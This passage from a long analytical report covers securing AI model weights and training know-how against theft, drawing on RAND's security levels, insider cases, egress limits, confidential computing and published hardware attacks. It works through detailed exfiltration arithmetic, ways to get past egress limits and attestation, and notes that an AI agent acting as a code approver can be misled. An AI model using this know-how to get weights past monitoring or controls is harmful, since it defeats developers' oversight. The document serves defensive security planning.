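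If distillers already have unmarked answers, only a test of finished models, such as DuFFin, could help trace the copies, and the benchmark gives little reason to rely on such a test. The provider can still watermark the next model's answers. The watermark would need to work from the day of release, because distillers can switch to a new model within a day, as MiniMax did.

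## Restricting access to the weights inside the developer

Quotas, watermarks and hidden reasoning protect a model's answers, but they do not hinder someone who has the weights. Stealing the weights gives the thief an exact copy of the model, whereas distillation usually produces a weaker one. The thief can also read the model's logits and hidden states, which makes the stolen model a better teacher for smaller models than the API is.

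Weight theft is also harder to contain than distillation. A provider that discovers a distillation campaign halfway through can close the accounts and withhold further answers. Once the weights are stolen, it has nothing left to withhold and can't recall the file or make it expire. Running the copy also costs very little compared with building it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but estimates that generating 1,000 tokens costs under half a cent.

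In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. Nothing technical stopped a recipient from passing the files on. About a week later, somebody posted them on the forum 4chan, where anyone could download them and use the model without accepting the licence. Meta could ask websites to take down links, but it could not delete the copies people already had, and RAND describes the leak as irreversible.

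### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and compiled 38 ways to steal a model's weights. The methods range from exploiting out-of-date software to bribing an employee or storming the building, and include model extraction and distillation. Some are inexpensive, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer.

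The experts then estimated how likely each of five classes of attacker would be to succeed with each method against an average technology company. Eight methods seemed out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for states. Each security level describes the protection that would probably stop the matching class:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
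| SL1 | Amateurs | Access rules; a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights only on servers; hardware login keys; tests by outside experts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | A few central copies; narrow interfaces; two-person approval; insider screening |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | Physically separate storage; hardware limits on outgoing data |
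| SL5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | Near-total isolation, which RAND considered unachievable in 2024 |

The higher levels also require independent layers of defence, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent only if it should still hold after every other layer has failed. Strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another, so encrypting the weights well does not protect them if a forgotten copy sits on a test server.

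The levels summarise the opinions of RAND's experts, who largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the strongest attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state. A company's claim to have reached SL2 therefore has a fairly clear meaning, but a claim to have reached SL4 is open to argument.

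Outsiders have little evidence for placing a developer on this scale. Many of the experts believed that organisations had already adopted many of the measures, especially at the lower levels. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the lower levels of a similar scale for training methods. Both are general impressions that don't rate named companies.

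### Who can reach the file

A laboratory needs copies of the weights for training, research and serving customers. At SL2, researchers may copy them to another server if the security team can find and control the copy. At SL3, they can no longer do this, and the weights stay in a few centrally managed places. Every new full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

Encrypting the stored weights protects them if someone steals a disk, as long as the key is kept on a separate system. The weights must be decrypted for the processor to use them, so they are exposed while the model is running unless the hardware also encrypts its memory.

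Most employees who work on a model need to use or study it, but few need a copy of the weights. RAND describes several ways to provide this access at SL3. For example, a developer can offer a short list of approved functions, such as one that accepts text and returns tokens. The security team has to review each function for indirect leaks. If a function returns a single weight, someone could call it a trillion times to copy the model. A researcher who can choose the error score used in training could define it to equal a particular weight and read its value from the score.

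For more flexible work, researchers can run any code on a server that returns only a small amount of data, such as 400 kilobytes an hour. If they need unlimited output, they can work in a room whose computers have no outside connections and where nobody may carry storage devices in or out.

Root certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, offer a precedent for building in access restrictions from the start. They keep their most sensitive keys in devices that can sign a certificate but are designed never to reveal the key. RAND recommends developing a similar device for model weights, but in 2024 it knew of none.

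Adopting narrow interfaces late is disruptive because researchers already depend on other tools. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their internal workings gives full access to the weights, so it fails the SL3 test. The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some said the weights could not be secure if more than a few dozen people could reach them, while others found cutting access that far unnecessary or impractical. RAND's SL3 example allows up to 100 people to run code under an output limit, up to 50 to work in the isolated room and up to 20 to make copies.

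At SL3, at least two people have to approve any change to the code that handles the weights, so one stolen password or one dishonest employee is not enough to change it. SL4 adds a wait of about 24 hours, so that an intruder who controls two employees' laptops can't propose a change and approve it overnight.

The system should also record every sensitive action in a log that accepts new entries but not edits. At SL4, the entries travel over a one-way hardware link to a separate network, where an intruder can't erase them. RAND also suggests placing a fake weights file on a poorly protected server and raising an alarm if anyone opens it, although many experts consider such decoys ineffective.

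Screening deals with the people who have permission to access the weights. RAND's SL3 example includes background checks for all employees and repeated screening every six months for those with access to the weights. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40% of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. That is a good argument for making it easy to report concerns, but in most cases there was no such warning.

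Loyal employees can also be a risk, because recruiters do not have to say whom they work for. RAND gives the example of an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast. A foreign agency could present stealing the weights as a way to slow AI down.

Developers now also have to decide what AI agents may do on their internal systems. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files. An agent that runs under an engineer's login has all of the engineer's permissions and can use them much faster. Under the principle of least privilege, each agent would have its own identity, a credential that expires when the task ends, and no right to open the weights or change the logs. Two people should approve any change to code that handles weights. If an agent gives one of the two approvals, an attacker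 who can mislead the agent needs to deceive only one employee.

### How fast the weights could leave

A thief who gets past these controls still has to move a very large file, and an egress limit, which caps the rate of outbound data, makes this slow. Transferring one terabyte of model weights takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second. At 1 megabit a second it takes about 93 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice the theft.

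The thief can shorten that time by compressing the weights. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but models still work fairly well with four. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral leaked in a compressed form of this kind. Many large models are also divided into "experts", groups of weights of which only some are used for each token, and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. The table shows what this does to the one-terabyte model, assuming it starts at 16 bits per weight:

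| Egress limit | All weights, 16 bits each (1 TB) | All weights, 4 bits each (250 GB) | A quarter of the weights, 4 bits each (62.5 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 32 megabits a second | 3 days | 17 hours | 4 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 23 days | 6 days |
| 50 GB a year | 20 years | 5 years | 15 months |

RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file.

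The developer can't lower the limit indefinitely, because the model's answers also have to leave the building. A token takes up about four bytes of text, or 32 bits, so a data centre that generates a million tokens a second for its customers sends out about 32 megabits a second. Any limit below that would cut off paying customers, but at that rate a thief could still copy out the whole terabyte in about three days.

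Compression also helps the defender, though less. Sending each token as a number from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes only 17 bits, which roughly halves the traffic. Using shorter codes for tokens to which a language model assigns a high probability could reduce it further, since a token with a probability of one half needs only one bit. But the computer that decodes the text outside the protected network needs the same model, so the developer would have to use a smaller one that it doesn't mind losing.

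RAND's example for SL4 is a hardware limit on outgoing data, set at 5% of the size of the weights per year across all connections. For the one-terabyte model, this is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 400 tokens a second. If each answer appears at 50 tokens a second, a protected site could serve only eight customers at a time. This limit looks unworkable for a commercial service, and RAND says that the right threshold needs more research.

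A more practical approach is to send customers' answers out through separate, simple hardware that carries nothing else. The developer could then compare the volume of answers with the number of tokens it billed for, and set a very low limit on all other traffic. A thief might still hide pieces of the weights in answers to accomplices' accounts. If 1% of the million-token site's output carried stolen data, it would take 18 days to steal the smallest copy in the table and about 290 days to steal the full file. RAND recommends watching for output that people can't read, which would catch the crudest attempts.

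Limits also have to cover all accounts and sites together, because a thief can spread the copying across them, as distillation campaigns do with customer accounts. RAND suggests that researchers might each get a quota of one gigabyte a month, with no more than 50 such accounts. One researcher would need 83 years to remove a terabyte, but all 50 accounts together could do it in 20 months, or remove the 250-gigabyte version in five. RAND also proposes a combined limit of 1% of the weights a year, but for this model that would be 10 gigabytes, less than a single researcher's annual quota. Similarly, a thief who copies a different tenth of the file from each of ten data centres at once, at 1 megabit a second per site, needs nine days instead of 93.

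RAND's experts argued heatedly about egress limits, which cap how much data can leave a network. Some called them incredibly useful and easy to reconcile with legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and very damaging to it. Based on the arithmetic, a tight limit seems workable for a research server that returns charts and test scores, but not for a data centre that answers millions of customers. Egress limits also don't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building.

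### Anthropic's limits on a working laboratory

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3, which included more than 100 new security controls. Most of these controls follow practices already established elsewhere. For example, an employee who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic described its limits on data leaving its systems as more experimental.

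Anthropic called these limits "preliminary" and gave no figure for them. It expected that they would eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to remove the weights before anyone noticed, which implies that they were not yet that low. The early benefit was better intrusion detection, because to set any limit Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. It had to trace these flows in a network that its staff were already using, whereas a laboratory that had started with a limit would have had to account for each flow when creating it. Anthropic's list of remaining work included reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls.

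The new standard was meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary employees. It did not cover states that specifically target Anthropic, or insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. RAND's SL3 covers insiders in general, so Anthropic was aiming somewhat lower than SL3 for the people with the easiest access to the weights. At the time, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked on security or related tasks.

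Anthropic has since changed how it reports progress. Its February 2026 policy introduced a public roadmap whose goals it describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* page says the company had achieved two of the goals by April. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company completed another in October, which involved testing its safeguards, but that goal concerned misuse of the models rather than theft. Completed goals show some progress, but an outsider trying to judge the risk of theft would learn more from a measured egress rate or the results of a simulated break-in.

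Anthropic also had several security lapses in 2026. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, describes a reported breach in April in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach the Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began. In March, a misconfigured website system revealed information about the same model, and Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. The article does not describe any theft of weights, but an egress limit designed to catch transfers of a terabyte would not have prevented any of these lapses.

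### An insider at Google

The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, shows that an employee can take valuable material without accessing the weights. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer.

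During those months Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and by early 2023 was founding another company in China. Ding pitched potential investors an AI supercomputer based on a modified copy of Google's design. In December 2023, after the documents had been in the cloud account for at least seven months, Ding downloaded them to a personal computer and resigned within two weeks.

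A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended the theft to benefit the Chinese government or knew that it would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stand, but Ding is appealing. The US State Department has imposed sanctions on Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

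Trade secret law worked better here than it does against distillers, because Google had kept the documents confidential and could identify who took them. But the prosecution came after the theft. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That helped Ding against the charge of working for a government, but it also suggests that internal controls were weak, since a disorganised thief kept copying documents for nearly a year.

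Egress limits would not have stopped Ding. If a page holds 3,000 characters, 2,000 pages come to 6 megabytes, which take 48 seconds to upload at 1 megabit a second. Even if diagrams made the files 100 times larger, uploading them would take less than an hour and a half, and Ding spread the uploads over 11 months. To catch this kind of theft, a company has to look at what employees copy and where they send it.

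### Why know-how is harder to contain than a file

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the approach of RAND's 2024 report to training methods and other technical knowledge. They identify 44 ways a rival could obtain this knowledge and define five security levels for protecting it. Participants in their study thought that approaches through people were highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Employees also give methods away by accident, in conference talks or casual conversation.

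Weights are large enough for an egress limit to help protect them, but a valuable training method may be short enough for a visitor to read off a screen. Many more people also need to know the method than need to see the weights. An engineer can test a model through a narrow interface without seeing the weights, but can't improve a training method without understanding it.

In a case from San Francisco's AI industry this autumn, prosecutors accuse a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. No court has convicted the engineer. If the accusation is true, any recorded conversations could have been carried out of the building without crossing the company's network.

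Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing knowledge more strictly at each level to limit what a single leak can reveal. One team might know how the company selects its training data, and another how it schedules the training. An employee who leaves for a rival then takes only part of the method. But researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams, which these divisions make harder.

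The lower two levels mostly involve ordinary good practice, such as limiting documents to people who need them. The third adds formal classification of information, separated networks and a programme to detect insider threats. At the top two levels, staff might have to work in isolated, shielded rooms and accept limits on travel, remote work and what they may discuss. Such rules are more disruptive than comparable protection for weights, because researchers may hardly notice that they can't open the weights file, but limits on discussing problems with colleagues will affect them every day.

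A company can protect its weights and its methods at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that protects its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2 because it considers the weights a more likely target. Protecting the methods more strongly than the weights would make less sense, since stolen weights reveal some of the methods behind them.

Adding protection late also works less well for knowledge than for weights. A developer can keep a new model's weights under strict controls from the first day, even if copies of older models are scattered across its servers. But limiting what teams share with each other protects only what the company discovers afterwards, because employees who learned the earlier methods still know them and can take them to their next job.

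## Protecting a model that runs on someone else's hardware

A developer that controls the machines running its model can cap outgoing data and restrict who opens the weights. But many models run on machines that someone else controls. App makers put small models on customers' phones, some developers install models on customers' servers, and many rent computers from cloud companies. Whoever operates the machine may be able to read its memory and may want a copy of the model.

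Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said an employee of an early-access customer had released the Mistral model that leaked in January 2024. Strict access rules in Mistral's own offices would not have prevented the leak.

### Models on phones

Anyone can download an app, unpack it and look through its files. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun and colleagues (2021) examined 46,753 popular Android apps from American and Chinese stores and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. In 41% of these, the developer had left the model unprotected, so copying it took almost no skill. Many of the models recognised faces or read bank cards.

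Encrypting the model file offers limited protection, because the app has to decrypt the model before using it. Sun and colleagues ran a sample of the protected apps and copied the decrypted model from the phone's memory in 66% of them. If the same share held for all the protected apps, models could be copied from about 80% of the 1,468 apps, including the unprotected ones.

*DeMistify* (Ren et al., 2024) later automated the theft. Its program finds the model in an app and the code that prepares the model's inputs, so a thief can use the model without understanding how it works. The program succeeded on 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (83%). The two studies chose their apps differently, so the figures don't show a trend, but they give no sign that protection had improved much.

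Better hardware could make the weights harder to copy. *Tessera* (2026) proposes a design for devices whose main processor and AI processor share memory, as they do in phones. The weights stay encrypted in the shared memory, and the device decrypts them only inside the AI processor. A separate security chip supplies the key after checking the app's signature. However, an app developer can't add this hardware to phones that people already own. For now, the safest choice is to put a model on the phone only if the developer could tolerate its theft, such as a small model distilled from its flagship.

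### From start-up to decrypted weights

Suppose the law firm is not allowed to send its clients' contracts outside the office, so it asks the provider to install the model on the firm's own server. On an ordinary server, the firm's administrator could copy the weights. *CloakLM* points out that the weights are sent unencrypted to the graphics processor's memory, where they stay in large, continuous blocks for as long as the service runs. Confidential computing is meant to let the firm operate the server without being able to read the weights.

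Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how such a service could work. Pattern Labs is a security company now called Irregular. The provider encrypts the weights with a key, K, and gives the firm the encrypted file. It keeps K on a key server of its own. The firm's server then goes through five steps:

1. **Measured start-up.** The main processor sets aside an area of memory that even the server's operating system can't read. It loads the program that will run the model and calculates a fingerprint, m = H(program), using the same kind of hash function that ties reasoning blocks to their conversations.
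2. **Attestation.** The program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The processor signs a statement containing m and the public key, e, with a signing key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
3. **Release of the key.** The provider's key server checks the signature and compares m with the fingerprint of the program it approved. If both are correct, it sends back Encrypt(e, K), which only the holder of the matching private key can open.
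4. **Decryption.** The program recovers K, decrypts the weights inside the protected memory and sends them to the graphics processors (GPUs) over an encrypted connection. The GPUs have their own attestation, and NVIDIA's will not run customers' programs until they pass it, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*.
5. **Inference.** The firm sends in contracts and receives answers, while the weights stay inside the protected area.

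If the administrator changes the program so that it also writes the weights to a disk, m changes and the key server does not release K. But the check shows only that the server is running the approved program, and that program may have a flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend keeping the program small and letting every party read its source code. Each party should also be able to compile the code and check that the result is identical to the approved program, which would expose anything the builder had secretly added.

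When the provider fixes a flaw in the program, it has to withdraw its approval of the old version. Otherwise the firm could start the old version, obtain K and use the flaw to extract the weights.

The provider also has to decide where to keep K. A cloud company's key service is convenient, but someone who takes over the provider's administrator account there could change the rules and decrypt the weights without touching the protected server. A key server on the provider's own machines avoids this but is difficult to build securely. RAND's two highest security levels require the key to be created and kept inside the protected memory.

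### Whom the owner still has to trust

With this design, the provider no longer has to trust the law firm's administrators, but it still has to trust Intel or AMD for the main processor, NVIDIA for the GPUs, and whoever wrote and compiled the program. Anyone who obtained a manufacturer's signing key could falsely certify an unprotected machine as secure.

Outsiders can inspect only part of the hardware they rely on. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that one component of NVIDIA's system, the kernel module, is open source. The researchers tested what they could reach and had to speculate about some of the rest.

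In a rented cloud, the same company may supply both the machines and the protection. Amazon's Nitro servers, for example, use Amazon's own technology to keep Amazon staff out, so a model owner who doesn't trust Amazon gains little from an assurance signed by Amazon's hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite an independent review of Amazon's claims, which helps somewhat.

Attestation also identifies the software a server runs but not where the server is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on seven ways of tying attestation to a network connection. None stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine after the user had checked a genuine one. The weakness affected Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp, among others.

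### The cost in speed

Confidential computing used to have a reputation for being slow, but on recent GPUs the cost can be small. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work with the protection on and off on a server with eight of NVIDIA's B200 GPUs:

| Work | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Answering requests on four GPUs | 1.5% |
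| Answering requests on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| The same, with answers of only 256 tokens | 14% |
| Answering on one GPU with unmodified standard software | 35–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13%, or 24% with 8-bit numbers |

The GPUs calculate as fast as before, but encrypting the instructions and data that move between chips causes a delay. Each instruction to a GPU takes at least 12 millionths of a second longer, so software that sends thousands of small instructions slows down most. Bundling the instructions removes much of this delay. The GPUs also exchange a lot of encrypted data while the model processes a prompt, and the resulting delay per token is smaller when the answer is longer.

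The law firm's requests, which send a long contract and get back a short list of clauses, are therefore among those that lose more speed. In a test with 32,000-token prompts and 256-token answers, one model lost 14.5% of its speed. Another model, split across the GPUs in a way that needs less communication, lost only 1.9%.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from reporting small performance losses, but NVIDIA's results are similar. In NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the newer B300 lost between 1.0% and 7.5% of its output. The article advertises 98% of normal performance, but the average over its 14 tests is closer to 96%. NVIDIA also has an obvious interest in reporting small losses. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the older H200, where losses are large for small inputs and small batches but shrink as these grow.

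These tests each used a single server. When a provider spreads one model over several servers, their GPUs normally exchange data directly, but NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks this, so the data takes a slower route through the main processors. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the added delay, which could matter more for the largest models than anything in the table.

### Attacks on the protected hardware

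In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed an attack that forges attestation. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that fits between a server's memory and its motherboard and records the traffic between them. The researchers built it for less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

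The device can't decrypt what it records, but Intel's servers encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always has the same encrypted form. When the processor's attestation software signs a statement, it reads entries from a small table, and the choice of entries depends on a secret number. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of every entry, then matched the later reads against that list. This revealed the secret number piece by piece, and they used it to obtain the attestation key.

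With the key, they could sign a false attestation for any machine. They also presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and passed both checks while running GPU programs with no protection. Their targets included blockchain services and a chatbot interface, but not the weights of a commercial model. However, a law firm that forged its attestation this way could probably get the provider's key server to send K to an ordinary server, where the administrator could copy the weights.

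The attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system, and the law firm has both. A thief in a large cloud company's data centre would have to get past the guards and take over the software, so the same processor protects a model much better in a well-run data centre than in a customer's office.

The manufacturers do not plan to fix this on current processors. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research does not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD gives the same reason for offering no mitigation in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Chuang and colleagues report that Intel also indicated it could not repair the memory encryption with an update.

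Intel (2025) advises customers to understand the physical protection of the machines they rely on. That is reasonable advice for someone renting from a cloud company, but it is little help to a model owner whose customer keeps the server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND's SL4 and SL5 security levels call for protected hardware that also resists physical attacks, which Intel and AMD do not promise.

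Other attacks require less equipment, or none. Before TEE.fail became public, KU Leuven had announced Battering RAM, an attack that used a device costing under 50 euros. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented a small board that someone can install in minutes. It stops the memory from storing new data, so the processor reads old data that still decrypts correctly. The researchers used this to forge attestation on Intel's servers. As with TEE.fail, the attacker also needs control of the server, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

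*Mior* (2026), published the same month, describes an attack on AMD servers that is more worrying for rented clouds because it needs no physical access. During start-up, the operator redirects some of the security processor's memory traffic to a device they control. The start-up checks still pass, but the table that controls access to protected memory is not set up. The operator can then read that memory or forge attestation.

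A thief may not need to forge anything. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research showing that a malicious cloud operator can infer private data from how a protected program uses the processor's shared resources. Intel says careful programming can prevent this, which leaves prevention to the program's developers.

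A model owner can reduce the danger by releasing keys only to specific processors that it knows are in secure buildings. Some blockchain services began doing this after TEE.fail. This restriction makes confidential computing more useful in large clouds, but rules out most customers' own premises.

### A service built to keep its operators out

Apple designed its Private Cloud Compute service to keep its own staff from seeing what the servers process. The service, announced in June 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple's aim was to protect users' privacy, not its models, but the mechanism is similar to the one in the law firm example. The user's phone withholds the request until the server has proved what it is running, just as the provider in that example withholds a key.

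Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) explains that the servers have no remote login or debugging tools and can send out only the kinds of log entries Apple specified in advance. A phone encrypts each request for servers whose software fingerprint appears in a public log. Apple can add entries to this log but can't remove them unnoticed, so it would be hard to give one person's phone a secretly altered version. Apple also publishes the software for researchers to inspect and run with demonstration models.

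The same restrictions would make it harder for an engineer to copy weights from a running server. They would not protect copies that Apple keeps elsewhere for training and testing, and Apple's promises cover users' requests, not weights. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* gives the security of model weights as one of two main reasons for developing similar technology.

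Apple could leave out remote login because no engineer yet relied on it to repair the service. A company with an existing service would first have to find other ways to diagnose faults. Encrypting the models in the next version of the apps that Sun and colleagues studied would take much less effort, but unencrypted copies from earlier versions would remain on customers' phones and in collections of old apps.

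A provider that copied Apple's design would lose much of its ability to detect distillation campaigns, because nobody can read the requests on Apple's servers and each one is deleted after it is answered. As with zero-retention contracts, the provider could still run a classifier inside the protected memory and export only a warning. This conflict between privacy and monitoring may soon become more common. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a probability of about 70% that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such services by mid-2027.

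### After the copies have been delivered

If the provider has given the law firm only encrypted weights, the provider keeps some control, because the server has to request K each time it starts. The provider can refuse the request when the contract ends or when someone discovers a flaw in the hardware. A customer whose server has no outside connection needs the key on site, so the provider can't withhold it at startup.

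Refusing K also doesn't protect weights the firm has already extracted. The firm still has the encrypted file, which it can store until someone leaks K or finds a way to break the encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "harvest now, decrypt later". The provider can encrypt its next model with a new key, but K will still decrypt the old file.

The provider can't replace the processors in its customers' servers. Intel's 4th-generation Xeon processors, which the TEE.fail attack affects, came out in January 2023, less than three years before the attack became public. A provider that runs a model on its own machines can move it to better hardware after such an attack, while one that has delivered copies has to persuade every customer to buy new servers. It therefore makes sense for a provider to start a customer it is unsure about on the API, or to deliver an older model first. It can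 hand over the newer weights once it knows more about the customer and the hardware.

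## Building protection in compared with adding it later

OpenAI and Google restricted the API settings that leaked part of their models within months of hearing about the leak, but nobody can take back a stolen weights file. Security by design made little difference to the API leak but would make a very large difference to weight theft. Research on ordinary software supports only part of the broader claim its supporters usually make, that protection is cheaper and works better the earlier a company builds it in.

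### What software projects show

The claim about cost goes back to Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), which collected figures from large projects at companies such as IBM and TRW. Correcting a mistake in the requirements could cost about 100 times as much after delivery as while engineers were still writing them. By delivery, programmers had written code that relied on the mistake, and other people had written tests and manuals for that code. In small projects, the correction cost closer to five times as much.

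Menzies, Nichols and colleagues tested the rule on newer data in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2017). They studied 171 projects from 2006 to 2014 whose developers had recorded when each problem entered the software, when they fixed it and how long the fix took. Problems that survived into later phases did not consistently take longer to fix. The researchers suggest that Boehm's effect may be a relic of older ways of working, or may occur only in some kinds of project.

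Both findings could be right. The 171 teams all used a disciplined method with frequent reviews, which may have caught the worst mistakes early. Boehm and Victor Basili wrote in 2001 that a good architecture keeps late fixes cheap even in large systems by confining most of them to small, separate parts. For example, a provider whose output filter is a separate program can replace the filter without changing the model.

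Neither study measures what attackers take before a flaw is fixed. Changing an API may take a programmer a week in either its first year or its fourth, but waiting until the fourth gives outsiders three more years to exploit the flaw.

Building protection in can also remove a whole class of flaw, as Google's experience with Android shows. In the languages C and C++, a mistake can let software read or write memory it should not, and attackers often use such mistakes to take over a device. The compiler for Rust, a newer language, rejects most code that could do this. Google started writing more of Android's new code in Rust and other safer languages, and the number of these memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and to under 20% in 2025. Google's engineers estimated in 2025 that Android's Rust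 code had about 0.2 such flaws per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 for its C and C++ code.

Android was more than ten years old when Google made this change, so the figures are also good evidence that late redesign can work. Google left most of the old code alone, and changing how programmers wrote new code was enough to reduce the total number of vulnerabilities. Google's engineers calculated that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code, because people find and fix flaws over time. Unlike old code, a forgotten copy of the weights on a test server does not become safer with age.

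For a model provider, the closest equivalent to using Rust is leaving logit bias out of the API, so that attackers cannot misuse it. No similar design choice prevents distillation, because distillers use the answers that the provider sells.

### When early protection pays

A simple sum shows what the dispute over Boehm's ratio does and does not settle. Suppose protection costs c if a company builds it now and k times as much if the company adds it later. The company will turn out to need it with probability p, and if it has waited, it also suffers a loss L before the repair is ready. Building early is cheaper on average when

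c < p × (k × c + L)

Suppose a start-up can protect its weights for $1 million now or $2 million later, and thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone will try to steal them. If a late repair undid all the damage, waiting would cost $200,000 on average, so the start-up should wait. It should build early only if a theft would cause more than $8 million in losses that the repair couldn't undo.

With Boehm's ratio of 100, waiting would cost $10 million on average even if the thief took nothing. If late work costs no more than early work, as Menzies and colleagues' results suggest for many projects, waiting would cost $100,000. The ratio matters much less when L is large. A theft that cost the owner $78 million, RAND's figure for training GPT-4, would justify early protection at any of these ratios. For the last layer of a language model, which has no known use to a thief, L is close to zero.

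### Controls that have to start years ahead

A company cannot always buy protection later, however much it pays, so the sum does not always apply. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describe what a developer would have to start years in advance to reach SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. They wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from leading AI companies. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

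The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Its 43 controls add to NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already use. Thiergart and colleagues started with the controls that take a long time to put in place, because a developer that waits until the danger is obvious will not have time to construct buildings, influence chip designs or develop a vetting programme. Later versions will cover the rest.

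The building's protections need to come first, because an owner could hardly fit them around a data centre already full of running machines. Every computer that can reach the protected models has to be in a "Red Zone", built to an adapted version of the US intelligence agencies' standard for secret facilities. The walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them, and people enter through pairs of interlocking doors. Shielding stops the computers' electromagnetic emissions from escaping, because a capable state could extract information from them. Racks that process the most sensitive models need a second shield that weakens emissions by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power.

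The choice of site also affects how the developer can train. The weights stay in enclaves, each inside a single facility, and hardware limits how much data can leave each enclave. Larger transfers between enclaves have to go on encrypted disks. Spreading one training run over several sites requires their machines to exchange data constantly, so developers that train this way might have to stop or find a very different method. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question, but a company choosing between one large site and several smaller ones has to decide before it is answered.

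The lead time is clearest for control SA-4, which covers the purchase of AI chips. The contract has to specify chips that store their own keys, keep the main processor out of their memory, encrypt data sent to other chips and resist tampering. Engineers have to include these features before tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues say the features take years to develop but give no exact figure. If they took three years, a developer that wanted protected chips at the end of 2028 would have had to agree on the features by the end of 2025, before the draft came out.

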